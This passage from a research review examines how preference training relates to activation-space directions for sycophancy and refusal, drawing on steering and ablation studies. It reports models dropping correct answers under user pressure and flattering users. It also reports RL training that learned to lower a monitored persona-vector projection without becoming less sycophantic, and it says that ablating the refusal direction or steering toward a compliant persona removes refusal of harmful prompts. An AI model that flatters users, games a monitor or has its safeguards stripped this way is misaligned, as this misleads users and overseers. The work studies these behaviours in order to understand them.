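The analyst then added contrasts unrelated to the behaviours under study, including weather and public transport. The distance for transport grew 4.09 times. Post-training seemed to have made the models more sensitive to differences between texts in general. The targeted contrast stood out from the unrelated ones only at the SFT stage, not in the final checkpoint of either model.

It is easy to see how this can happen. Suppose an activation is the sum of a part *m* that all texts share and a part *d(x)* that depends on the text. The shared part cancels when one subtracts one average from another:

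$$\Delta\mu = \overline{d}_{\text{emergency}} - \overline{d}_{\text{neutral}}$$

If training triples every *d(x)*, the distance along this axis triples, and so do the distances along unrelated axes, such as those for transport or weather. Dividing by the length of the activation doesn't correct for this when *m* accounts for most of that length. Growth along an axis is therefore evidence of a specific change only if unrelated axes grow less, and the same applies to shrinkage.

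*GRAFT* uses 20,439 prompts to compare four pairs of models before and after preference training. One of its measures of internal change was 20 to 46 times larger for value-laden concepts than for factual ones, and three null-baseline controls supported the conclusion that the change was specific to alignment. The change was concentrated at layer 14, layer 20 or layers 29–30, depending on the architecture. The change from DPO appeared to occupy fewer dimensions than the change from RLHF, but with only four pairs it is hard to separate the effect of the training method from differences between the models.

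## Sycophancy and the RLHF direction

Researchers often blame sycophancy on preference training. They argue that people tend to prefer responses that agree with them, so training on their preferences makes agreement more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this should happen.

### How a reward for agreement changes a model

They start from the ideal solution to the RLHF objective given earlier, but with β in the numerator of the exponent, so a larger value means stronger optimisation:

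$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(\beta)}$$

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let *A* be 1 for a response that agrees with the user and 0 for one that corrects them, so that the average of *A* is the model's rate of sycophancy on this prompt. To find how the rate changes with β, take the logarithm of the formula and differentiate. The term β*r* contributes *r*, and the derivative of log *Z* is the model's current average reward:

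$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\log\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_\beta[r]$$

Responses with above-average rewards become more likely, and the rest become less likely. The effect on average sycophancy is therefore

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[A]=\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[A\,(r-\mathbb{E}_\beta[r])\big]=\mathrm{Cov}_\beta(A,r)$$

Sycophancy rises when agreement is positively correlated with reward among the responses the model already gives. Because *A* is either 0 or 1, the covariance of *A* and reward equals *p*(1 − *p*)Δ, where *p* is the current rate of agreement and Δ is the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting.

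Suppose the model agrees half the time, and every agreeing response scores 0.4 higher than every correction. With β = 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*^0.8, or about 2.2. The odds go from 1:1 to 2.2:1, so the model agrees 69% of the time after training. The same reward difference raises agreement much less in a model that rarely agrees, because *p*(1 − *p*) is small. A model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time ends at 2.2%.

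Raters who choose the agreeing response only 60% of the time would produce a gap of about 0.4. In the standard reward model, the gap between two scores is the log-odds that people prefer one response to the other, and log(0.6/0.4) is about 0.4. But a majority preference for agreement doesn't guarantee a positive gap, because Δ averages log-odds. If the agreeing response has a 60% chance of winning in nine comparisons out of ten and a 1% chance in the tenth, the average is about −0.1.

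Strong optimisation can also reverse the effect of the average gap. Suppose that agreement starts at 50%, all corrections score 0.5, and 90% of agreeing responses score 0 while the other 10% score 3. Corrections have the higher average, so weak optimisation reduces agreement. At β = 2, however, the few very high scores raise agreement to about 94%.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to agree and 64 with an instruction to correct the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

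They also sampled ordinary responses from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more samples per prompt, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction. A version trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than the SFT version, even though the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. This is consistent with the formula, since a few large gaps can outweigh many small ones, but other effects of training could also explain it.

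The theorem and these tests concern how often a model agrees, not its activations, so they don't show that training moves the model along a sycophancy direction. Suppose we could read both agreement and reward from the same activations, as *d · h* and *w · h*. A positive covariance between the two would be statistical entanglement, which is possible even when *d* and *w* are perpendicular. We can therefore infer little about the cosine between the two directions from evidence that rewards amplify sycophancy.

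### One sycophancy direction or several?

The cosine also depends on which sycophancy direction one uses. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separated sycophantic agreement (repeating a user's false claim), genuine agreement (repeating a true one) and sycophantic praise (flattering the user with phrases such as "You are brilliant"). They used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts, and kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when the user gave no opinion. They computed a difference-of-means direction for each behaviour from activations at the end of the response.

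In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. The similarity fell to 0.6 by layer 20 and 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately from layer 35. The direction for praise had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both throughout. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern.

The two kinds of agreement differ in whether the claim is true, so the later layers may just be adding a truth signal to a general agreement signal. Suppose agreement adds a vector *g* to the activation and truth adds a perpendicular vector *t*. Sycophantic agreement then lies along *g* − *t* and genuine agreement along *g* + *t*, which gives

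$$\cos = \frac{\lVert g\rVert^2-\lVert t\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2+\lVert t\rVert^2}$$

With no truth signal, the cosine is 1. It is 0.6 when *t* is half as long as *g*, and 0 when they are equally long. The measured fall in the cosine could therefore come from the model working out whether the claim is true, with no separate mechanism for sycophantic agreement. This would fit Pandey's finding that sycophancy directions overlap with directions for false statements.

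Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered the models along each direction. They divided the change in the target behaviour by the largest change in either of the other two, and averaged this ratio over layers:

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 23.1 | 17.2 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 26.3 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 8.0 | 36.8 |

These ratios are weaker evidence than they seem that sycophantic and genuine agreement have separate directions, because a single agreement direction could have produced the same results. Before steering, the models agreed with essentially every true claim and almost no false ones. The researchers then steered towards sycophantic agreement and away from genuine agreement. Steering towards a single agreement direction would raise sycophantic agreement but not genuine agreement, which was already near its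 maximum. Steering away from it would lower genuine agreement and barely change sycophantic agreement, which was already near zero.

A test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, avoids some of this problem. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with a user's misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs and with a true claim in 5.8%. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered these rates by 4.5 and 0.2 percentage points. The first fall is more than 20 times the second in percentage points, but only about three times as large relative to the starting rates (9% against 3%). Steering along genuine agreement changed that behaviour by 0.9 to 1.2 points and sycophantic agreement by 0.2 to 0.5, a much sharper separation in relative terms, so the two behaviours are at least partly separable.

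The case for treating praise separately is stronger, because steering along the praise direction had no measurable effect on agreement in TruthfulQA. But the researchers created the praising responses by putting a compliment before the answer, so the direction may partly track a type of phrase.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, instead divided sycophancy into three modes by motive. They had Gemma 2 respond to 948 situations while playing someone who wanted harmony, sought approval or feared conflict. A classifier given only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, while linear probes identified it perfectly from layer 14 onwards. The system prompts spelled out each personality, so the difference in activations isn't surprising. Without those prompts, probes still reached 96.7%, though the situations involved different kinds of social pressure. All three modes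 shared one dominant direction and differed in smaller components. Adding the main directions for approval-seeking to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the shift in behaviour, but removing each mode's directions from runs in that mode had less than 7% of the effect of erasing the whole layer, so the model evidently has other ways to produce the same behaviour.

Directions very different from the usual sycophancy direction can also reduce sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered two models with vectors for roles such as a sceptic or a judge, extracted without any sycophancy data. The best of these achieved 68–98% of the reduction from a vector built to target sycophancy, although their cosine similarities with it were below 0.17 in absolute value. An RLHF direction could likewise be nearly perpendicular to the usual sycophancy direction and still increase or reduce sycophancy.

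### Predicting when a model will give in

Researchers extract most sycophancy directions from text that already contains the agreement or flattery. A direction that predicts whether a model is about to give in is harder to find. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for one in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. The models answered trivia questions, and the user then expressed doubt, claimed expertise, sounded upset or said everyone else disagreed. The models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, respectively.

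The researchers recorded the activation just before the second response. For each question where the model gave in under one kind of pressure but held firm under another, they subtracted the average activation when it held firm from the average when it gave in. They then averaged these differences over questions to get a direction. In a pilot with 52 conversations, this direction separated the two outcomes for Qwen with an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But Qwen's activations have 1,536 dimensions, and with so few examples a difference of means can separate almost any labelling of the data used to compute it. On held-out questions in the full study, the AUROC was 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, below the minimum of 0.70 that the researchers had set in advance. The same procedure found a direction for whether the user had pushed back at all, with an AUROC of 1.

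Their next study, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026), extended the search to eight models. These are the held-out AUROCs at each model's best layer:

| Parameters | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.678 | |
| 1–1.5B | 0.632 | 0.569 |
| 3B | 0.617 | 0.655 |
| 7–8B | 0.778 | 0.710 |
| 14B | 0.720 | |

Only the models with at least 7 billion parameters passed 0.70. Projecting the direction out of every layer of Qwen 7B lowered the rate of giving in from 17.8% to 13.0%, a fall of 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3) and a relative reduction of about 27%. In Llama 8B, the rate rose by 1.4 points (interval −2.0 to +4.8). Most of the behaviour in Qwen therefore doesn't depend on this direction, whereas removing the refusal direction can largely eliminate refusal.

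Aamir and Bin Adil suggest that removing a direction has an effect only if the direction predicts the behaviour well. They removed the weak direction from Qwen 1.5B as a control, and the rate changed by −2.1 points. But the interval runs from −5.9 to +2.1, so it doesn't exclude an effect as large as the one in the 7B model. Removing random directions from Qwen 7B would have been a better control. The direction may also partly reflect how the user pushed back, because every comparison within a question was between different kinds of pressure.

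Smaller models can still have sycophancy directions. Yang and colleagues found one in SmolLM3 3B by comparing answers that matched a user's opinion with answers that didn't. Steering the model along this direction raised a judge's sycophancy score for open-ended responses from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100. However, they read the activation at the answer, while Aamir and Bin Adil had to predict an answer that the model had not yet written. The two studies also examined different behaviours, so a direction for matching a user's opinion can't substitute for one that predicts giving in.

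### Yielding to pressure and updating on evidence

A model that never changed its answers would score perfectly on a test of whether it gives in to users, but it would also ignore good evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model drops a correct answer when the user merely suggests a wrong one, and how often it corrects a wrong answer when given a relevant reference note. Across four datasets, Llama 3.1 8B dropped correct answers 70.5% of the time and corrected wrong ones 60.7% of the time. For Qwen3 8B, the rates were 17.1% and 53.7%.

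Training a model to yield less to pressure often made it update less on evidence too. After DPO trained Llama 3.1 to resist pressure on a fact-checking dataset, it yielded 32.9 percentage points less often and updated on evidence about 50 points less often. DPO to encourage updating on maths problems raised updating by 15.0 points and yielding by 11.7. But on questions about obscure people and things, training the same model to resist pressure cut yielding by 41.9 points and raised updating by about 10. Training on both goals together worked on three of the four datasets for Llama, but on only one of the four for Qwen.

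Ma and colleagues think that yielding to pressure and updating on evidence share some of the model's internal mechanisms. They computed a "yielding" direction as the average change in activations when the user applies pressure, and an "updating" direction as the average change when the user supplies evidence. The cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across models and datasets. On TruthfulQA, the two behaviours shared 32 to 45 of their top 50 neurons and 26 to 35 of their top 50 attention heads.

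The cosines probably overstate the overlap between yielding and updating. Both directions are computed by comparing a conversation containing a second user message with one that has none, so both include the effect of receiving any second message. Aamir and Bin Adil's perfect AUROC for pushback suggests this effect is easy to detect. The averages also include questions where the model held its answer under pressure or failed to use the evidence. A fairer comparison would subtract activations for a neutral follow-up message and separate the cases where the model changed its answer from those where it didn't.

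Removing the component that the two directions share helped only modestly. Of the 36 steering settings that Ma and colleagues tried on TruthfulQA, the number that improved updating without increasing yielding rose from 5 to 10. Some settings would meet that standard by luck, so this is weak evidence that steering can reliably separate the two behaviours. The trade-off in training is better supported. Because of it, a fall in measured sycophancy could reflect either better judgement or a general reluctance to change answers.

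### When the persona vector and the judge disagree

If preference training rewards agreement, one remedy is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising. In the example with a reward gap of 0.4, the penalty is also 0.4, and the model would still agree half the time. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

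A small student project shows how two plausible sycophancy detectors can diverge during reinforcement learning. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice science questions in which the user always believed the wrong answer. One version of the model earned a reward only for correct answers, while another lost part of its reward when a second language model judged its response deferential. The project also measured the responses' projections onto a sycophancy persona vector at layer 20. Steering the original model along this vector had raised the judge's score from 4 to 90 out of 100, so the vector clearly could affect sycophancy.

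| Reward | Change in judge's score | Change in projection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | −2.97 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Judge's penalty, first run | −4.43 | +0.292 |
| Judge's penalty, second run | −7.48 | +0.216 |
| Judge's and projection penalties | −1.69 (not significant) | −2.76 |

Training with the judge's penalty made the responses less deferential according to the judge, but moved them slightly towards sycophancy along the persona vector. The original model's activations showed almost the same shift when it read the new responses, so the change was in the text the trained model wrote rather than in how it represented a given text. Adding the projection to the penalty made the projection fall sharply without significantly changing the judge's score, which suggests that the model had learned to lower the projection rather than to be less sycophantic.

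The rises in projection were only about a tenth of the standard deviation across the original model's responses. The project covered just one model and one task, and either detector could have been wrong. Even so, a shift along a persona vector does not by itself show whether sycophancy has increased or decreased, particularly when training rewards or penalises a related score.

### Which kinds of sycophancy preference training affects

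The best causal evidence concerns models that abandon correct answers. Blank and colleagues compared Olmo 3 before and after DPO, and also changed the training pairs. Nearly half of the original pairs came from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, and the larger model gives in to pushback 22.5 times as often. DPO on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected labels, the rate was 0.6%, compared with 12% after SFT. They also trained 15 models on responses from various pairs of larger and smaller models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave in.

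The training data contained almost no examples of users pushing back. A search of about 260,000 pairs found 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and none of those showed sycophantic agreement. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspect pairs had little effect. The covariance formula explains what happens when a reward favours agreement on a given prompt, but not how training on unrelated prompts creates such a reward. The increase in sycophancy didn't require human raters who prefer agreement, because the labels favoured the larger model. Six other methods that train on preferred and rejected responses raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO. SFT on the preferred responses alone had less than half the effect.

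Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, connect this behaviour to activations. They ran DPO with an added penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nu(z,v)^2\right]$$

Here *z* is an activation, *v* is a direction for sycophancy, and ν measures how much *v* contributes to the model's preference for one response over the other. The penalty lets the model represent sycophancy but discourages it from using that information to distinguish preferred from rejected responses. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the penalty reduced sycophancy without changing the preference data, whereas methods that changed only the data or the loss had failed. DPO's effect on sycophancy therefore seems to depend at least partly on an identifiable direction. This doesn't show that the average change from DPO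 points along *v*, because that would require comparing the training shift with *v* directly.

The evidence on agreement with users' opinions is more mixed. DPO increased agreement in Tülu 3, mostly on philosophy questions. Preference training left it unchanged in SmolLM3, which already agreed with users 96.1% of the time before SFT because of an intermediate training stage. Yang and colleagues found that preference data overlaps geometrically with sycophancy directions they built from opinion questions, but given these results, that overlap need not change how often a model agrees with users' opinions.

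Excessive validation in personal advice rose most during SFT in all three of Yang and colleagues' model families. Preference data suggest that preference training has a weaker influence. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded responses in three preference datasets and found the preferred ones somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, though, and many of the largest differences occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured the praise direction only in finished models, so their results don't show whether preference training moves a model along it.

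Some of the sycophancy that a model learns from SFT could come from preference training in an earlier model. Yang and colleagues point out that other language models wrote much of the SFT data, and that those models had already gone through preference training. How much of the sycophancy comes from this source can't be determined from checkpoints of the new model alone.

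## Refusal and the RLHF direction

Refusal is the best-known case of a behaviour that a single direction seems to control. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, removing one direction stopped the model refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. If preference training taught models to refuse, an RLHF direction should overlap heavily with this one. But researchers have since found more than one refusal direction, and much of refusal seems to come from SFT and pretraining.

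### Why one direction was enough

The 2024 result shows that one direction is enough to control refusal, but not that it is the only one. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found "concept cones" in 2025, infinite families in which every direction can control refusal. A cone contains every direction made by adding a few basic directions with positive weights. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) were the basic refusal directions, (0.6, 0.8) would work too. An RLHF direction of (1, 0) would then have a cosine similarity of 1, 0 or 0.6 with "the refusal direction", depending on which of the three the researcher had found.

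Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, suggests why refusals of very different requests have so much in common. Refusals in training data tend to start with the same few words. Take an example that starts with token *r*. If *e_k* is the output vector of token *k* and *p_k* is the probability the model gives it, the gradient of the SFT loss for that first token, at the last layer, is

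$$\nabla_h L = -e_r + \sum_k p_k\, e_k$$

Training pushes the activation towards *e_r* and away from the average vector of the words the model would otherwise have used. If every refusal starts with "I", every example pushes towards the same vector, whatever the request.

Labunets fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B to refuse harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different opening words across the refusals from 1 to 16. With more opening words, the refusal signal spread over more directions, and refusal depended less on the main one. The single direction may partly reflect stock phrasing in the training data, though this evidence comes from one small model. The fine-tuning also trained the model to imitate example refusals, so a concentrated refusal direction can arise without preference training.

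### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The usual comparison of harmful with harmless instructions mixes harmfulness with the model's decision, because the model refuses the first set and answers the second. Suppose that recognising harm adds (3, 0) to the activation and deciding to refuse adds (0, 4):

| Instruction | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (3, 4) | (3, 0) |
| Harmless | (0, 4) | (0, 0) |

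The usual comparison gives the vector (3, 4), which is (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length one. Its cosine similarity is 0.8 with the refusal direction and 0.6 with the harm direction. Separating the two directions requires both harmful instructions that the model wrongly answers and harmless ones that it wrongly refuses. Comparing refused with answered instructions that are all harmful, or all harmless, isolates the refusal direction, and comparing harmful with harmless instructions that got the same response isolates the harm direction.

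Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used all four groups and read the activations at two token positions. At the last token of the instruction, harmful instructions clustered together whether or not the model refused them. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, instructions clustered by whether the model refused. They took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second, and report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two in Llama 2.

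Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone couldn't show that the two encode different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each instruction, asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless instruction along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", so the two directions clearly have different effects. But "No" is also a natural way to start a refusal, and steering along the refusal direction produced "No" for a harmful request too. This push towards "No" could have hidden a change in the model's judgement of harm, so the test can't show that the judgement stayed the same.

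Other results suggest that refusal can change while the recognition of harm stays much the same. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong, and fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely affected how they represented harm. Preference training could also change one without the other, so an RLHF direction might overlap with the representation of refusal but not that of harm, or the reverse.

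The cosine of 0.1 probably exaggerates the separation, because the two directions come from different token positions. The harm and refusal axes that Rodríguez and colleagues compared were nearly parallel in most models. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared all four groups at a single token position in Gemma 2 9B. The direction separating refused from answered prompts had a cosine of 0.47 with the usual refusal direction when the prompts were harmful, and only 0.10 when they were harmless.

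These numbers don't fit the toy example. If harm and refusal added together, the difference between refused and answered prompts would be the same for harmful and harmless ones, but the cosine between the two differences was about 0.28. Noise is unlikely to be the main reason, since repeated estimates of the less stable difference, the one for harmless prompts, agreed at 0.77. Mistaken refusals seem to involve a partly different representation from justified ones.

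### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of eleven categories of refusal, including hate speech, professional advice, requests that treat the model as human, requests beyond its abilities and questions too incomplete to answer. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several were close to perpendicular. Safety and policy refusals formed one cluster, while refusals due to the model's limits or unclear questions formed another.

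Ten of the eleven directions used the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison. As in the earlier example with a shared neutral set, this alone could produce cosines of around 0.5, so the categories may be more distinct than they appear. But some of the differences may reflect the topics of the requests rather than how the model represents the decision to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied between types of risk, while refusal directions were more consistent.

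Despite their different directions, the eleven categories had similar effects when Joad and colleagues steered with them. At full strength, nearly every direction made the models refuse almost everything, harmful or not. This is a weak test, because few differences can show when every rate is near 100%. Results from Gemma at lower strengths are more informative:

| Direction | Strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
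|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 30 | 98% | 65% |
| Treating the model as human | 30 | 95% | 38% |
| Treating the model as human | 60 | 100% | 66% |

At the same strength, the hate-speech direction caused many more refusals of harmless prompts than the other direction. Doubling the other direction's strength produced nearly the same results as the hate-speech direction. So the two directions differ in how strongly they act, but have a similar trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones.

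The choice of direction also affected the wording of the refusal. Steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as human produced reminders that it isn't human, while the direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues explain the pattern with SAE features. They ranked the features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. At each of three layers, about 880 of the top 1,000 features were shared by all eleven categories, and the rest were specific to certain subjects or styles. The shared pool of harmless prompts may have inflated this overlap too. The common features also don't fully explain refusal, because projecting out the safety direction left about 30–50% of refusals in the categories for model limits and unclear questions.

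Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, represented each kind of refusal by a plane instead of a single direction. They wrote requests in five categories, such as copyrighted material and deception, and gave the models each request twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to refuse. For each category, they found the two perpendicular directions along which the resulting differences in activations varied most. If the columns of *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the directions for two categories, the overlap between their planes is

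$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{2}\,\lVert B_1^\top B_2\rVert_F^2$$

This is the sum of the squared cosines between the directions of one plane and those of the other, divided by two. It is 1 for identical planes and 0 for perpendicular ones. If two planes share one direction and their other directions are perpendicular, it is 0.5.

The planes initially overlapped heavily because they shared a signal for the choice between refusing and complying. After Sharma and colleagues removed the two components that best tracked that choice, the average overlap was still 0.67 in Llama 3 8B, 0.33 in Mistral 7B and 0.27 in Gemma 2 9B, compared with about 0.0005 for random planes. The categories therefore share more than the final decision, but how much more depends on the model.

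Projecting out one category's plane changed the model's preference for refusing in the other categories 91–96% as much, on average, as in its own. Random planes had effects 147 to 319 times smaller. But the researchers had not yet removed the decision signal from the planes they used in this test, which could account for most of the effect on other categories. The overlap between two planes poorly predicted how strongly one category affected another. Planes closely aligned with the decision tended to have larger effects, and the effects were often asymmetric.

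### Refusal and the Assistant Axis

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, compared the refusal direction with the Assistant Axis, which separates the default Assistant from other roles. They also built a persona vector for a "compliant" character that shares information freely. At layer 20, the cosine similarities were:

| Pair | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
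|---|---|---|
| Refusal and Assistant Axis | −0.118 | −0.060 |
| Refusal and compliant persona | −0.180 | −0.279 |
| Compliant persona and Assistant Axis | 0.100 | 0.127 |
| Refusal and a random direction | 0.015 | −0.032 |

The refusal direction and the Assistant Axis are nearly perpendicular in both models. Llama's cosine of −0.118 is more than seven standard deviations from the zero expected for random directions, but Pandey's shuffled labels could produce much larger cosines. Zhong and Li report no shuffled baseline, so the small negative values may not mean anything. In Qwen, the sign changes between layers, from 0.078 at layer 12 to −0.089 at layer 26. The comparison also mixes token positions, since the Assistant Axis comes from the model's responses and the refusal direction from the end of the prompt.

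The negative cosine with the compliant persona partly results from how Zhong and Li built the vector. They contrasted prompts that told the model to answer fully with prompts that told it to be evasive. Several of the evasive prompts told it to refuse, so the vector should point somewhat away from refusal.

Its causal effect was much larger than the cosine might suggest. Steering towards the compliant persona cut Llama's refusals of 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen's from 69.0% to 31.9%. More than half of Llama's steered responses were neither refusals nor harmful answers, and these were typically incoherent or off-topic. But general damage to the models is unlikely to be the explanation, because both still answered all 50 harmless questions coherently.

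Zhong and Li's main evidence that the persona acts in later layers is that projecting out its direction at layer 20 restored Llama's refusal rate to 96.8%. But they also added the persona vector at layer 20, so this mostly undid the steering. Their test at layer 22 is more informative. Projecting out the persona direction there restored refusal to 85.9% in Llama and 75.7% in Qwen, while projecting out a random direction left the rates at 1.6% and 32.3%. The persona component evidently still affects refusal two layers after the researchers add it.

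*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* also argues that the model still computes a refusal signal and that the persona prevents its expression. Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 failed to restore refusal in Llama, while adding it at layers 22 and 24 restored it to 65.5%. However, the layer 14 addition itself seems to impair refusal. With the persona component removed at layer 22, Llama refused 85.9% of the time without the layer 14 addition and 31.9% with it. We can therefore be more confident that refusal depends on the persona than that it lies "downstream" of it. The paper's workshop abstract claims only that personas "can condition refusal", which is closer to what the evidence supports.

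A small cosine is compatible with a large causal effect, partly because steering can involve a large push. In Llama, moving an activation ten units along the compliant persona lowers its projection onto the refusal direction by 1.8. If the original projection was small, that could be enough to stop the model refusing. The small cosine therefore doesn't rule out direct cancellation, although Zhong and Li suggest that it does.

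The other reason is that later layers can combine two perpendicular signals. Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0), the persona direction is (0, 1), and the model refuses when the score *w · h* is positive, with *w* = (1, −1). For the activation (4, 0), the score is 4, so the model refuses. Moving five units along the persona direction gives (4, 5), with a score of −1, so the model complies even though the projection onto the refusal direction is still 4. The persona direction affects refusal through *w*, which can't be recovered from the cosine between the two directions.

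The same could be true of an RLHF direction, but these experiments don't show that it is. Zhong and Li steered with the compliant persona, not the Assistant Axis. In Lu and colleagues' tests, steering towards the Assistant only slightly increased outright refusals.

### Refusal after different kinds of post-training

Comparing models before and after post-training gives a more direct view of where refusal comes from. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, extracted refusal directions from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, Meta's Instruct version and Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint, which started from the same base. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with the other two. Directions for truthfulness, by contrast, were highly similar in all three models. Du and colleagues then added each refusal direction to activations on harmless prompts and measured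 how often the model refused:

| Source of the direction | Base model | SFT model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| SFT | not reported | 100% | 98% |
| Instruct | not reported | not reported | 100% |

They conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, so the base model's version transfers poorly. That is clearly true for the Instruct model, but the base direction worked quite well in the SFT model. The SFT direction also worked almost perfectly in the Instruct model, even though different organisations trained the two models. SFT without preference training can therefore produce a refusal direction that works in a preference-trained model.

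The cosine between the base and chat directions could be low even if the representation of refusal didn't change. In the toy example, a chat model that refuses every harmful instruction and answers every harmless one gives a difference of means of (3, 4). If a base model represents harm and refusal in the same way but refuses only 20% of harmful instructions, its difference is (3, 0.8). The cosine between the two is 0.79, although only the refusal rate differs. The real base model refused 21% of harmful prompts, so its "refusal direction" may mostly represent harm.

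Labunets found little refusal in the OLMo 2 1B base model, but the SFT checkpoint already refused nearly all of 60 harmful prompts. Its refusal direction was closely aligned with the final model's, so DPO and the later reinforcement learning mostly left it unchanged. Projecting the direction out had a smaller effect on the SFT checkpoint than on the later ones. Later training may have made refusal more dependent on this direction, but the data also changed between stages, so we can't attribute the difference to DPO itself.

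Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models with each of three methods: ordinary SFT, SFT on responses that reason about safety before answering, and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which adds to the SFT loss a term that favours the preferred response over the rejected one. All three methods moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. The SFT and ORPO directions were the most similar pair in every model, which is unsurprising because ORPO includes the SFT loss. In the later layers of Gemma 2 9B, their cosine similarity fell only from 0.8 to 0.72.

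The behaviour of the SFT and ORPO models was much less alike. These are the percentages of adversarial requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark that produced harmful answers:

| Model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.8% |

ORPO used a different set of prompts for its training pairs, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a model can become much better at refusing harmful requests while its refusal direction stays similar. The direction captures how activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts, but it doesn't measure how readily the model refuses a disguised request.

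How much preference training affects refusal also depends on the method and the model. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) examines a harmless kind of refusal, where a model declines to answer because an image lacks the necessary evidence. SFT and ORPO raised the refusal rate to 84–95% across three models. After DPO, the rate was 89% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but only 40% and 31% for two sizes of InternVL3.

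### What the base model contributes

Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests too. In *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), Kissane and colleagues report that the base models they tested refused 48% of harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both refused 3% of harmless requests. For Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, steering with a refusal vector from the chat model could induce or suppress refusal in the base model. Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat training strengthened a mechanism that these base models already had.

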